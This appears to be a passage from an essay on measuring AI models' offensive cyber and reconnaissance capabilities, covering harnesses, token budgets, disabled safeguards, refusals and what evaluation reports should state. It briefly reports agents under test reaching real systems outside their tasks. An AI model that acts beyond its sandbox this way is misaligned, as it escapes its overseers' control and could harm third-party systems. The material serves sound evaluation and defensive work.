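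There is other evidence that recent models can find weaknesses nobody has described. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real software. Astra could not have remembered these flaws, because nobody had published them. However, finding a new flaw in a program is a different task from working out which flaws apply to one installation.

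An exercise by AISI comes closer to that task. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of its own research platform. They found several, including one in the cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users and that no CVE record could have described. But people directed the search, and nobody knows how many misconfigurations the models missed, so the exercise doesn't give a success rate.

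Forecasting is also hard when the target is unfamiliar. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test was all or nothing, so progress is hard to predict because steady improvement on individual steps looks like a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish 11% of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish 60%, and at 99% it will finish 90%.

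A forecaster would learn more from separate scores for the stages of an attack, including reconnaissance, than from a final score that stays at zero until shortly before it reaches 100%.

Test conditions also have to stay the same over time. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and it limits every model to reading and writing 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and these models completed nearly all of them, so the suite can barely measure by how much they exceeded the trends.

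Results on familiar targets are also evidence of offensive capability. Even on a new network such as Zero Energy, models can use what they learned about Windows in training, as human testers would. A model that can only recall well-known flaws is still a threat to an organisation that hasn't patched them. Missotten and colleagues note that real intrusions often begin with known vulnerabilities, stolen credentials or phishing.

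### Setting safeguards for a model with tools

A developer can't assume that users will run its model without search, scanners or a good agent program. The choice of agent program alone can nearly double a score. In Peng and colleagues' main comparison, which used one DeepSeek model throughout, the agent programs Cruiser and LuaN1ao scored 42 and 83. Two general-purpose coding agents with very simple prompts scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the programs designed for penetration testing.

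A low score may reflect a weak agent program. An evaluator can check by running a second program, ideally a general coding agent, on the same targets. Stormbreaker, a testing tool from the US Department of Energy, lets users make this kind of comparison by changing one component, such as the prompt or the tools, while holding the others fixed.

A small token budget has a similar effect. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it succeeded every time on all six. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

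Refusals can lower a score as well. According to its safety overview, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that look for misuse, and has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high risk. Two evaluators with different accounts could therefore get different scores from the same model. AISI had these safeguards disabled for Zero Energy, so its results measure the model's capability without the restrictions an ordinary user would face.

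Suppose an agent is given 100 targets, refuses 30 and is right about 42 of the other 70. It scores 42% if refusals count as errors and 60% if the evaluator excludes them. The 42% describes the model as released, while the 60% is a rough estimate of its ability without safeguards. That estimate may be too high if the model mostly refused the difficult targets. Running the same targets with safeguards disabled would measure this ability better.

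Whether to allow internet access during tests is harder to decide. AISI had allowed it so that agents would have the same tools as an attacker, but restricted it after several incidents in 2026 in which agents being tested at different organisations reached real systems outside their tasks (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Offline tests are safer, but they may underestimate what an attacker who can search the internet could do.

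How much a developer's safeguard would achieve depends on what attackers can do without the model, which even a well-tooled score doesn't measure. Suppose novices with a scanner and a search engine identify 55% of the weaknesses in a test, and 60% when the model helps them. Blocking the model's help would change little. If they identify only 15% without the model and still 60% with it, the safeguard matters much more. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

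Safeguards on one company's service are also useful only for a limited time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models with openly available weights, which people can run on their own computers, to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. It bases this on AISI's estimate that such models are four to six months behind the best ones, according to Help Net Security.

### Judging present danger from end-to-end outcomes

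An attack that fails halfway is much better for a network's owner than one that succeeds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations must go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive targets, and should include active defenders.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* makes a related case for testing whole scenarios. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them, and Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But if a model can't combine the tasks, its single-task scores overstate how dangerous it is. Single-task tests could still underestimate risk because an agent in a long operation can recover from a failure by trying another route. For both reasons, adding up the scores for each stage doesn't reliably predict the outcome of a whole operation.

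But outcomes can also mislead. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The result therefore provided almost no information about the skill the range was built to test.

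An agent can also do useful reconnaissance even when its attack fails. In tests that required agents to exploit a known CVE, Peng and colleagues found that about 57% of attempts matched the target to the right CVE but failed to exploit it. These attempts count as failures, but they would help a person who knew how to exploit the flaw and needed to know where it was. The decoupling study also found the reverse, with agents exploiting some weaknesses only after somebody had named them. People and models working together could fill either gap.

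Successful attacks also need scrutiny. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved the second model time and money. Real attackers can do this too, but in a test the second model may get credit for the first one's reconnaissance. CTF-ABACUS rescored agents after finding that they had recovered more than a quarter of their flags without demonstrating an exploit.

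Applying results from a range to real networks requires further assumptions. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have triggered alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond. This matters particularly for reconnaissance, because an agent that floods such a range with probes can do as well as one that sends a few careful ones, but would be much easier to catch on a monitored network.

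In other respects, Zero Energy may have been harder to compromise than real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said it may be more secure than many live company networks. He cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, but it rests as much on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many networks are run as on the range result. The size of that share can't be estimated from twelve successes out of twelve on the range.

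### What a report has to state

Published studies often leave out the information needed to interpret a reconnaissance score. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on attacks driven by language models. All 19 reported whether the agent completed each task, but only 6 analysed the sub-tasks in detail, and the papers defined sub-tasks differently. Reconnaissance scores from two such papers may therefore measure entirely different things.

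| What to report | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| What counted as a correct answer | Naming a CVE, describing the weak component and completing an attack are different tasks |
| Starting position, hints and target details | An agent that starts inside a network skips the outside reconnaissance |
| Documents and internet access | The agent may have found the answer instead of inferring it |
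| Age and familiarity of the targets | The model may remember well-known products and published solutions |
| Exact model version, safeguards and refusals | A newer checkpoint or a different account can change the result |
| Agent program, tools and budget | Any of these can hold back a capable model |
| Number of targets, runs per target and intervals | Repeated runs on one target say little about others |
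| Defenders and penalties for alerts | Without them, noisy probing costs the agent nothing |

Time and cost figures need the same care. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and several headlines cited the five-hour figure.

A usable statement of a result can be short, as in this example for an invented model: "With safeguards disabled, the model identified the applicable weakness and cited valid evidence on 31 of 50 servers running invented products (62%, 95% interval 48% to 74%). On 50 matched servers running well-known products, it did so on 41 (82%, interval 69% to 90%). It attempted each server once, from outside the network, using a general coding agent and up to 5 million tokens. It received only the server's address and could search a saved vulnerability database, but not the internet.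 It refused no tasks, and nobody was defending the servers."

A forecaster can use the 62% figure, and a developer can see that the test probably understates what a user with full web search could do. The test does not measure how often an attack would succeed, because the agent never attempted one.
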